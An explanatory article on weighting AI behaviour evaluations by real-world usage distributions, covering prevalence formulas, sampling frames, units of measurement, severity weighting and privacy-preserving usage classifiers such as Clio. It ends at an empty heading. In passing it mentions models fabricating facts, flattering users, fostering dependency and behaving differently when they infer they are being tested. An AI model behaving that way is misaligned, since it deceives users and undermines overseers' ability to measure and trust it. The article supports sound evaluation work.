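# Weighting AI behavior evaluations by real-world usage distributions

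## Why typical behavior depends on the mix of prompts

Usage-weighted evaluation measures how often an AI model shows some behavior across the requests people actually bring to it. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and most of the behaviors are unwanted, such as falsely claiming to have searched the web, producing sexual content that the developer's rules forbid, or flattering the user instead of giving an honest opinion. How often a model does any of these depends on the requests as well as on the model. Changing the set of requests will usually change the measured frequency, and sometimes changes which of two models appears to behave better.

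A *prompt* is the text that someone sends to a model. A *conversation* is a series of prompts and the model's replies. A *prefix* is the part of a conversation up to and including one user message, so a conversation with ten user messages contains ten prefixes. *Production traffic* is the conversations that a deployed system handles, and the *usage distribution* is the relative frequency of each kind of conversation in a specified body of that traffic. A *curated test set* consists of prompts that evaluators wrote or chose, usually because the prompts are hard, risky or easy to score.

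OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes two purposes of testing before a release. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in live use, and the other is to learn which unwanted behaviors the model has and how often they will occur after release. A curated set of prompts suits the stress test, because a random sample can't be relied on to include rare requests such as one for nerve-agent instructions. But curation is a problem for estimating frequencies, even when the prompts are real messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, describes a set called Challenging Prompts, whose results appear in the company's published safety reports. Its prompts all come from production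 traffic, but each was chosen because a model had already misbehaved on it, so a failure rate on the set can't be read directly as a failure rate in use.

### Maximal and typical performance

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when testing people. In work from 1949 and 1960, Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximal performance from measures of typical behavior. *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (Institute of Medicine, 2015) explains that people taking a test of maximal performance, such as an intelligence test, answer questions and solve problems as well as they can. People completing a measure of typical behavior, such as a personality questionnaire, describe what they would commonly do in a given situation. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Cronbach's description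 of the typical kind as "not what the person can do but what he does".

Paul Sackett and two colleagues applied the distinction to job performance in 1988. Performance is typical when people don't know they are being evaluated, haven't been told to do their best, and are observed over a long period. It is maximal when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to try hard, and need to stay focused only briefly. Sackett's group treated the two as ends of a continuum, so one measurement can be more typical than another.

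Typical and maximum performance can depend on different things. Klehe and Latham had business students rate one another's teamwork during ordinary working time in their first term and during a five-day period used to represent maximum performance. Ability tests predicted both sets of ratings, but measures of motivation predicted only the typical ones. An employer who hires based on a test of maximum performance therefore misses part of what determines daily work.

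The corresponding terms in AI are *capability* and *propensity*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors, such as stereotyping, toxicity and sycophancy. The analogy with employees is loose, because motivation has no obvious counterpart in a language model, but Sackett's conditions transfer better. Models sometimes infer that a prompt is part of a test, and Williams and colleagues warn that they may then behave differently. A few hundred prompts from one evaluator are also a very short observation of a system that answers millions of people.

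A claim about capability can be somewhat vague about conditions, because a model that proves a hard theorem once can prove that theorem, whatever else was in the test. A claim about propensity has to be more specific, because it describes how often a model does something, and that depends on which cases are counted. "This model deceives users 1% of the time" is incomplete without saying which users, in which product, over which months, with which tools switched on, and what the 1% is a percentage of. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make much the same criticism of current practice. They argue that evaluators reduce a tendency to a single score, which shifts with the mixture of situations in the benchmark.

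### Sampling situations as well as people

The idea that experimenters should sample test situations as carefully as test subjects is older than AI. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called it representative design in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). He observed that his colleagues took great care over how many people they tested but almost none over how many things they showed them. His examples came from studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a face. One researcher had 63 judges but only 12 photographs. In another case, which reached the literature from a newspaper, a crowd judged two people, trying to tell which was a railroad president and which was a criminal.

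Brunswik objected on statistical grounds that a result can generalize to new people but not to new situations, so he wanted a separate standard error for each. In one of his own studies, 25 judges rated photographs of 46 people. The correlation between the ratings of two traits had a standard error of 0.09 when he treated the photographs as the sample, and a closely related figure had a standard error of 0.04 when he treated the judges as the sample. The small number of photographs contributed more uncertainty than the small number of judges. He suspected that this was common because people are probably more alike than situations are.

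Brunswik also ran the design in its pure form, with one subject and many situations. An experimenter stopped a university student at random points in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object. He analyzed 93 of the 174 resulting situations. The objects ranged in size over about five powers of ten. A laboratory experimenter would not have chosen that range, and could not have learned from a handful of convenient objects whether her estimates stayed accurate across it.

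An evaluation of a language model also studies one subject in many situations. Brunswik thought that full representative design would require research projects of a size unheard of in experimental psychology. Projects of that size are more practical now because chat services record conversations as they run. Williams and colleagues, for example, analyzed about 1.3 million conversations.

### The rate as a weighted sum

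With those terms in place, the quantity that a usage-weighted evaluation aims at fits on one line:

$$r_c(M) = \sum_h D(h) \times P(c \mid h, M)$$

Here $c$ is the behavior of interest, such as a false claim to have used a tool, and $M$ is the model. The sum runs over every prefix $h$ that could occur. The usage distribution $D(h)$ is the share of traffic that consists of prefix $h$. $P(c \mid h, M)$ is the probability that the model's next reply to $h$ shows the behavior. Models generate text with some randomness, so the same prefix can produce a bad reply on one run and a good one on the next. The result, $r_c(M)$, is the *prevalence* of the behavior, here the share of replies that show it. Williams and colleagues define the same quantities in words, with $D$ standing for the prefixes they sampled from an earlier model's deployment.

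Almost every long prefix is unique, so nobody can list all the values of $D(h)$. An evaluator can instead estimate the sum by drawing prefixes at random from the traffic, generating one reply to each, and computing the share of replies that show $c$. This estimate is unbiased and doesn't require knowing any single $D(h)$. Alternatively, the evaluator can sort similar prefixes into groups, called strata, measure the failure rate in each, and average the rates, weighted by each stratum's share of traffic.

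A score on a curated test set is the same kind of sum with a different first factor. If $T(h)$ is the share of the test set that consists of prefix $h$, the gap between the test score and the rate in use is

$$\sum_h \left[T(h) - D(h)\right] \times P(c \mid h, M)$$

The gap is zero if the test has the same mix of prompts as real traffic, or if the model shows the behavior equally often on every prefix. Otherwise it is zero only by chance. Evaluators choose risky prompts because failures are more common on them, so $T$ is large where $P$ is large, and the test score is higher than the rate in real use.

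### Two models, two rankings

Inflation can raise some models' scores more than others and change their ranking, which does more harm than raising every score equally. Suppose requests fall into two strata, ordinary and sensitive, and two models have the following failure rates (the numbers are invented).

| | Share of test set | Share of traffic | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
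| Ordinary requests | 20% | 98% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sensitive requests | 80% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Overall, on the test set** | | | **8.02%** | **3.30%** |
| **Overall, in real traffic** | | | **0.30%** | **0.57%** |

On the test set, model A's failure rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 8.02% and model B's is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 3.3%, so A appears to fail more than twice as often. In traffic, A's rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.30%, and B's is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.57%, so B fails nearly twice as often. Per 100,000 replies in traffic, A fails 298 times and B fails 570 times. Of B's failures, 490 come from ordinary requests, which make up a fifth of the test set.

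Both pairs of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The test-set figures show which model fails more often when most requests are sensitive, which matters to someone worried about determined misuse or users in crisis. The traffic figures show what share of all the service's replies will be failures. Neither pair shows which model is safer overall, because a failure on a sensitive request may do far more damage than one on a recipe, and the formula as it stands counts all failures equally. The four rates within the strata are the most useful numbers in the table because a reader can recombine them for any mix of requests.

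Model B fails 0.4 percentage points more often than model A on ordinary requests, and A fails 6 points more often than B on sensitive ones, so their overall failure rates are equal when sensitive requests make up 6.25% of the total. Below that share A has the lower failure rate, and above it B does. If one model had been worse on both kinds of request, no mix could have reversed the order. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark comparison combines the difference between two models at each level of difficulty, which is a property of the models, with the spread of difficulty in the benchmark, which is set by whoever built it. The paper measures the mismatch between that spread and a target one by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For behaviors, matching difficulty would probably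 not be enough, because two equally hard prompts can elicit different kinds of misconduct.

Real test sets show the effect too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) assembled sets of 1,000 questions under four sampling rules and repeated this 100 times. One rule was purely random, one balanced the subjects, and the other two copied the mixes of existing evaluations. When each model's ranks were compared under each pair of rules, they differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. Some pairs of models swapped places even where the overall ranking stayed similar. These were capability scores, so the result applies to misbehavior only by analogy.

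Williams and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose rate in ChatGPT traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on Challenging Prompts had moved in the same direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a uniform sample of earlier conversations with the new model gave the right direction 92% of the time.

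A clean result needs the same caution as a bad one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes the test distribution, Q, from the deployment distribution, P, and concludes that finding no harm under Q implies nothing about P without some further assumption that links the two. In the invented example, a model with no failures on a set of purely sensitive requests might still share model B's 0.5% failure rate on ordinary ones, which would mean 490 failures in every 100,000 replies.

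Some researchers would rather avoid rates that depend on the mix of prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a hidden quantity, $\theta$, that belongs to the model, and give each test item an interval of $\theta$ values within which the model is likely to succeed. One item offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with 50% probability and 500 dollars with 1% probability. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious. The chance of success rises to 1 in the middle of the interval and falls to about one half at either edge. They estimate $\theta$ from a model's answers to many such items, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach beyond the original four traits, which included risk aversion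 and a readiness to make claims about things the model does not know.

If this works for the behaviors that developers worry about, it would give a better estimate of $P(c \mid h, M)$ that transfers to untested prompts, but evaluators would still need to find $D(h)$ separately. For example, to turn a model's risk aversion into an expected number of bad financial answers per 100,000 replies, an evaluator would need to know how often users ask for financial advice and what kind they ask for.

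## Choosing whose use counts and in what unit

An evaluator has to choose which traffic to study before measuring anything. Real-world usage includes both a teenager's homework questions to ChatGPT and the thousands of requests a company's software sends to the same model overnight. The *sampling frame* is the traffic that could have been sampled after all exclusions. The evaluator also has to choose a unit, because a failure rate can be measured over replies, conversations, users or the amount of text processed. This choice alone can change the reported figure for one model by a factor of nearly a hundred.

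### Replies, conversations, users and tokens

Williams and colleagues report failures per 100,000 assistant turns, which means per 100,000 replies. That unit suits a developer who is comparing two models, but a user may care more about the chance of meeting a failure at all. If each reply fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is

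$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a model that fails on 1 reply in 1,000, this gives:

| Unit | Replies | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 | 0.1% |
| A conversation with ten replies | 10 | 1.0% |
| A user's week | 100 | 9.5% |
| A user's year at the same pace | 5,200 | 99.4% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because failures tend to cluster on particular topics and on the people who bring those topics up. Suppose that 1% of users ask about a subject on which the model fails 10% of the time, that it never fails anyone else, and that everyone gets 100 replies a week. The model still fails on 1 reply in 1,000, but only 1% of users see a failure, and each of them sees about ten. So 9.5% is close to the most that this reply rate allows. (The true ceiling is 10%, which would require every failure to land on a different user.)

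In live traffic from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 322 replies per 100,000 with what they call fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. If these failures occur independently, a person who gets 100 such replies a week has a 28% chance of receiving at least one fabrication. The real share of users affected could be far lower if failures cluster among a few people, and the published rates can't show whether they do. OpenAI removed account-linked identifiers before the analysis, which protects users but also removes the obvious way to tell whether ten failures happened to one person or to ten.

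The unit also determines whose use counts most. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly, so a conversation with 40 messages was 40 times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one. If 99 people send 10 messages a week and one person sends 1,000, that person supplies about half of the messages in the sample. An average over users would give that person a weight of 1%.

Some harms develop over several replies. In a post on recognizing context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. Williams and colleagues had graders label only the last reply in each conversation, so their count might miss a chatbot that gradually encourages someone's delusion over forty replies, each tolerable on its own.

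Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, are a fourth unit. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Programming made up more than half of all tokens there in late 2025, up from about 11% early in the year. But programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If the same ratio holds for whole requests, a half share of tokens would mean that programming made up only 20–25% of requests.

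Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows the same distortion within chat. Among work-related conversations, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Token weights would therefore count one app as heavily as fifteen explanations. Such weights are sensible for estimating computing costs, but they are a poor measure of how many people a bad reply reaches.

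Even a "reply" is an ambiguous unit for coding agents, which edit files and run commands on the user's behalf. One instruction can set off hundreds of actions, and an evaluator can count the whole sequence as one case or count every step. Anthropic found that the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, has a single human prompt. In a failure rate per user message, each message would therefore cover far more of the model's work in Claude Code than in chat.

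### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusual in giving both a user share and a message share for the same concerns:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

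The two figures in the suicide row measure slightly different things. The user share requires explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rows also overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them considerably because the events are so rare.

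In the other two rows, the ratio between the columns roughly shows how concentrated the messages are. If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented number), people who show signs of psychosis or mania would each send about five messages a week with those signs, and people who show signs of attachment would each send about seven.

Small percentages can also represent large numbers of people. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reported the percentage alongside ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week. The German technology site heise, in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, reported the same 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations, but multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. The 1.2 million should be people. A person can have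 many conversations in a week, so the two totals would match only by coincidence.

All of these shares describe what users write, so they are part of the usage distribution and don't show how often the model responds badly. OpenAI mainly published changes in that rate. It estimates that undesired replies in live traffic fell by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, by 65% for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without a starting level, readers can't convert these reductions into a number of bad replies. The figure for self-harm and suicide also combines the effects of the improved model and additional safeguards.

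OpenAI did publish compliance rates for its hardest test conversations. The new model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of those about self-harm and suicide. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw out a bad answer.

Combining figures from different frames can produce impossible results. OpenAI's estimate of 0.03% for emotional attachment equals 30 messages in 100,000. In GPT-5.4 traffic from March 2026, Williams and colleagues found 32 replies in 100,000 that encouraged harmful dependency or manipulated the user emotionally. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the model failed more than 100% of the people who showed attachment. The figures come from different months, models and selections of users, and a reply can encourage dependency even if the user has shown no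 sign of it.

### Products, places and dates

Even within one company, products attract different work. Developers reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send it requests. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses of its API as automation, meaning the customer hands over a task with little further input, compared with about half of the uses of its chat product, Claude.ai. API use was also more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks making up 32% of API traffic and 24% of Claude.ai use (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to more automated work through the API, so a sample drawn only from chat would gradually lose them.

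The weights also depend on which models are counted. On OpenRouter, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that went to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testing these models only on office questions would miss about half of their use there. But OpenRouter's data are also selective. Aubakirova and colleagues took their categories from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts and replies, drawn from users who had agreed to classification in return for a discount, and the data exclude people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

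The mix of requests varies by country. According to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*, the most common topics among Claude users in India were homework, at 7.9%, and website front ends, at 5.1%. Assigning traffic to a country also takes some guesswork. Aubakirova and colleagues used the billing address, which can place a multinational company's whole staff in one country.

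Use also varies with the calendar. The personal share of conversations in Claude's chat products rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more emotional support and medical questions and less business correspondence. Anthropic also found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in mid-April would therefore be much better for estimating errors in tax advice during that week than during the rest of the year, for which it would be a poor basis.

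Williams and colleagues compared models over unequal periods. Their GPT-5 sample covers 14 weeks from August to November 2025, GPT-5.1 four weeks, GPT-5.2 about seven weeks including Christmas, and GPT-5.4 two weeks in March 2026. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Holidays and school terms may explain part of this, but OpenAI also changed its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, during those weeks.

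An evaluation can measure a model or a product. ChatGPT is a product that combines a model with a system prompt and various safeguards. If the model produces 100 forbidden replies per 100,000 and a filter blocks 90% of them, users see 10. The lower figure describes the risk to people who use the product with its filter on. The higher figure matters to anyone who builds on the model without the filter or wants to know what happens when the filter breaks. A report that gives either figure should specify the system prompt and the filters.

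Safeguards can change the sampling frame by moving conversations between models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Sampling traffic by model would then find fewer of these conversations under the original models and more under the safer ones. The safer models could show higher failure rates only because they received the harder cases.

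### What one sampling frame leaves out

The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues describes its frame in enough detail to examine. It includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, which reason at length before they answer. The authors also removed several kinds of traffic. Each restriction could hide something, although the right-hand column of this table is conjecture:

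| Left out of the frame | What this could hide |
|---|---|
| Users who don't allow the use of their data | Confidential work, and private matters that cautious people discuss |
| Models other than Thinking | Failures that are more common when a model answers quickly |
| Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history | Requests that people prefer not to keep, such as ones about sex, illness or crime |
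| OpenAI employees | Early use of new features, and deliberate attempts to break the model |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Office work, where a false claim to have finished a task can be costly |
| API traffic | Apps with their own system prompts, including companion apps, and automated replies that nobody reads |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Damaging actions, such as deleting the wrong files |
| Conversations with file attachments | Invented contents of documents, and malicious instructions inside files |

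OpenAI left out attachments because of a technical limit in its processing pipeline. The omission may still have a large effect for some behaviors, since a model has more chances to misrepresent a document when the user has supplied one.

The exclusions don't all push the results in one direction. Private chats may well contain more requests for forbidden content, so leaving them out would make the model look better. Employees who test the model's limits may provoke unusually many failures, and leaving them out would make ordinary use easier to see. If excluded traffic makes up a share $e$ of the total and fails at rate $r_e$, while the traffic inside the frame fails at rate $r_f$, the full rate is

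$$r = (1 - e) \times r_f + e \times r_e$$

A model might fail in 100 of every 100,000 replies inside the sampling frame and three times as often in the traffic the frame excludes. If the excluded traffic were a fifth of the total, the overall rate would be 140 per 100,000. If it were half, the overall rate would be 200. Correcting the estimate therefore requires both the size of the excluded part and some measurement of failures within it.

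Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic." The same filters apply to the conversations behind their forecasts and to the later traffic used to check them. Agreement between the forecasts and the later traffic is evidence that the method works for filtered traffic, but it can't reveal a mistake about Enterprise customers or Temporary Chats, because both sets of data exclude them.

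For coding agents, the authors built a separate frame from about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, sampled uniformly from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. OpenAI's staff are the right population for judging risks inside OpenAI, but they are probably a poor stand-in for a beginner who asks an agent to repair a small shop's website.

### When frequency is the wrong weight

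A usage-weighted average can be a bad guide to harm even when it describes its frame perfectly, because it gives most of its weight to whatever people do most, and use is very concentrated. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) ranked 35,014 occupational tasks by their share of prompts on Claude.ai. The top 100 accounted for just over half of the prompts and the top 500 for just under 80%. The remaining tasks, roughly 34,500 of them, accounted for the other fifth, an average of about six prompts in a million each. If one of those tasks were calculating a drug dose, a model could fail at it every time without visibly changing the overall rate.

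One remedy is to weight each failure by the damage it does. With $k$ standing for a stratum, such as medical questions, and $S(c, k)$ for the severity of behavior $c$ there, expected harm is frequency times failure rate times severity:

$$H(M) = \sum_k D(k) \times P(c \mid k, M) \times S(c, k)$$

Weighting failures by severity can settle comparisons that a plain failure rate leaves open. In the earlier invented example, model A had 98 failures on ordinary requests and 200 on sensitive ones per 100,000 replies in traffic, and model B had 490 and 80. A is the better model unless a sensitive failure is judged to be more than about 3.3 times as bad as an ordinary one, in which case B is better.

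Researchers grade severity in several ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, uses a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines how bad the content is with how likely it is to cause real harm. The paper compares models trained simply to refuse dangerous requests with models trained to give whatever help is safe. Failures by the second kind tended to be less severe, which a count of failures would have missed. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separately scores the objective severity of a harm and its likelihood for a specific user, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a large debt scores at the top of the likelihood scale for someone with no income, but might be harmless to a wealthy person.

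These scales rank harms but don't supply the multipliers that the formula needs. A harm rated 6 is worse than one rated 3, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse. OpenAI's top level also includes both an unlikely catastrophe and a very likely moderate harm, so its labels can't distinguish the two. An evaluator who wants a total has to choose the multipliers, and should show whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking of models.

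Rare catastrophes cause more trouble because they can account for most of the expected harm and still be too rare for a random sample to measure well. Suppose a model makes a minor error in 1 conversation in 1,000 and a disastrous one in 1 in 10 million, and that the disaster is 100,000 times as bad. The disaster then contributes ten times as much expected harm as the minor error, but a random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one. A service with 800 million weekly users would still have about 80 such disasters a week if each user had just one conversation.

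Small groups of users can disappear from an average in the same way. If speakers of one language account for 1% of traffic and their failure rate is 1%, ten times everyone else's 0.1%, the overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.109%. Worst-group reporting addresses this by giving the rate for the group that fares worst. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists this among the standard measures of unequal performance, but says it is hard to apply because there are few test resources for less common languages and the number of possible groups grows exponentially as evaluators combine characteristics.

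Dividing users by ten yes-or-no characteristics produces 1,024 groups. If 700,000 conversations were spread evenly over them, each group would have about 684. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 in every group, a typical group would have one failure or none, but the worst of the 1,024 would probably have four or five by chance, making its failure rate appear six or seven times higher than it is. An evaluator can limit such false alarms by naming a small number of groups in advance and setting a minimum sample for each, but this misses any group that nobody thought to name. Comparing groups also raises a privacy problem, because a developer would have to know or infer users' age, health or ethnicity.

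*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that leaderboards, the public rankings of models, should let readers pick the slices of use that matter to them and see how the models rank on those. To do the same with failure rates, a hospital would need the developer to publish a rate for each relevant slice, based on enough cases.

Some misconduct may not appear in a usage sample of any realistic size because it needs conditions that current users rarely or never create. Williams and colleagues give the example of a new model with an ability its predecessor lacked, such as access to a tool. Old conversations may contain nothing that would lead the model to misuse that ability. OpenAI therefore uses its replay of past conversations to supplement deliberate stress tests, and says that in its experiments the replay couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

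Stress tests can create such conditions, but their results are hard to combine with a usage-weighted average. If a model helps with a dangerous request in 9% of hard cases, that could mean a hundred incidents a day or none in a decade, depending on how often people make such requests and how persistently they try. Including the result in the average would require a value for that frequency, which past traffic can't be used to estimate if nobody has attempted the attack yet. Developers can instead set a separate limit for the stress test, such as no usable help with a nerve agent in any of 1,000 attempts, and apply it whatever the average in ordinary use.

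## Learning the usage distribution without reading users' conversations

To weight failure rates by use, an evaluator needs each stratum's share of traffic, and the direct evidence for those shares is in private conversations. People discuss illnesses, employers and marriages with chatbots, so developers have good reason to keep staff from browsing the transcripts. A million transcripts would also be too many for staff to read. The usual solution is to have a language model process each conversation and give researchers only the totals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published shares of use measured this way. Anthropic's system groups similar conversations and then names the groups, while OpenAI's sorts messages into categories its researchers chose beforehand.

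### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic published the design of its system under the name Clio and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) began with random samples of Claude.ai conversations. For a study of general use, they sampled a million conversations directly, so a conversation's length didn't affect its chance of selection. For a comparison of languages, they sampled the model's replies and passed on each conversation's transcript up to its latest sampled reply. Sampling replies favors long conversations and is closer to the weighted sum in the first section, which counts prefixes.

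Clio then extracts *facets*, attributes of a conversation such as its topic, language or number of turns. Ordinary code counts the turns. To identify the topic, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) writes a short summary of the request and is instructed to omit names and other private details. In one public example, a user asked in broken English how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and the summary described a request for code or guidance on that problem.

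Another model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of *k* centers, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats both steps until little changes. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues observe that types of conversation form a continuum, so some cluster boundaries are inevitably arbitrary.

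A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description, again with instructions to leave out private information. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model rates the privacy of each remaining description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

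Finally, a model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The graphics-processor question was in a narrow cluster about developing language models, which was part of a broader one about machine learning, within a top-level cluster called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An evaluator could use any of the three levels as strata, but the top one mixes requests that have little in common. The whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

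### How errors in the shares become errors in the weights

People had to read some conversations to check the results. Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged as possibly harmful, with Claude's summaries of them, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The typical mistake was to leave out some of the requests in a long conversation about several things. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

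Tamkin and colleagues then tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, written about 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a similar set about 18 harmful or unethical topics, the kind that matter most to a safety evaluation, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the writing and the sorting of the test conversations.

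These tests were somewhat easier than real use. The researchers gave Clio the 20 correct topics and had it match its own clusters to them, so the 94% is only weak evidence that Clio would have found the same topics unaided. Each synthetic conversation also had only one intended topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster.

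An accuracy of 94% can still produce a badly wrong weight. Let $w$ be a stratum's true share of traffic, $s$ the fraction of its conversations that get the right label, and $f$ the fraction of all other conversations that get its label by mistake. The measured share is

$$\hat{w} = s \times w + f \times (1 - w)$$

In the first section's invented comparison, sensitive requests made up 2% of traffic. A classifier that labels 94% of sensitive requests and 94% of ordinary ones correctly would put that share at 7.8%, because it mislabels 6% of ordinary requests, which are 49 times as common. Using 7.8% as the weight raises model A's estimated failure rate from 0.30% to 0.87% and model B's from 0.57% to 0.77%. The classifier's errors alone make A appear worse than B.

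With more categories, the mistakes spread out. If the 6% of mislabeled conversations fell evenly on 19 wrong topics, a topic with a true share of 2% would have a measured share of about 2.2%, but one with a true share of 0.1% would have a measured share of 0.4%, four times the true figure. Real mistakes probably concentrate on similar topics, such as crime fiction and requests for help with a crime, so the error would be larger for some topics and smaller for others.

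Mislabeling matters less if the evaluator measures failure rates on random conversations from the same labeled groups. Ordinary requests mislabeled as "sensitive" inflate that group's share, but they also lower its failure rate just enough that the overall failure rate is still correct. The errors don't cancel if the shares come from Clio and the failure rates come from separately written test prompts.

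Clusters have further problems as a source of weights. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release on their own. It also warns that Claude tends to describe minor faults in strong language, and may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy" in a cluster's description. Anthropic recommends against using these open-ended clusters to measure how common something is, and suggests classifiers with fixed categories instead.

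### Categories chosen in advance

OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), takes that approach to classifying messages from ChatGPT's consumer service. The research catalog Empirical Economics of AI lists the classified sample as about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI describes the study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations.

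An automated tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details from the messages. Five classifiers, each a language model with fixed instructions, then assigned labels for attributes such as topic. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of attacks on systems of this kind, reports that the longest list had 333 labels. OpenAI published only results aggregated over at least 100 users. To link use to occupations, the researchers matched users to aggregated employment categories inside a secure environment.

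The team was not supposed to read private messages, so they validated the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations that people can read and label. However, a classifier that works on WildChat may not work on private traffic. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. These errors were hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations.

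Fixed categories suit weighting because an evaluator can apply the same classifier to traffic and test prompts over time. But they can be too broad or incomplete. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance alone could include both a question about pruning roses and one about combining two medicines, and their average failure rate wouldn't accurately describe either. Clio's clusters are narrower and include uses that someone writing a fixed list might not think of, such as having Claude run a tabletop role-playing game.

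The two methods work better together. An evaluator could cluster a sample to find uses missing from the list of categories, add them, and then count with a classifier. The list should include a "none of these" option. Anthropic found that when a question requires Claude to make a judgment about every conversation, Claude makes one even without evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude infers that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. If the share of "none of these" grows over time, the list probably needs revision.

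Neither method will find a danger that occurs only once. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns shared by many conversations.

### Extracting a diagnosis from a cluster summary

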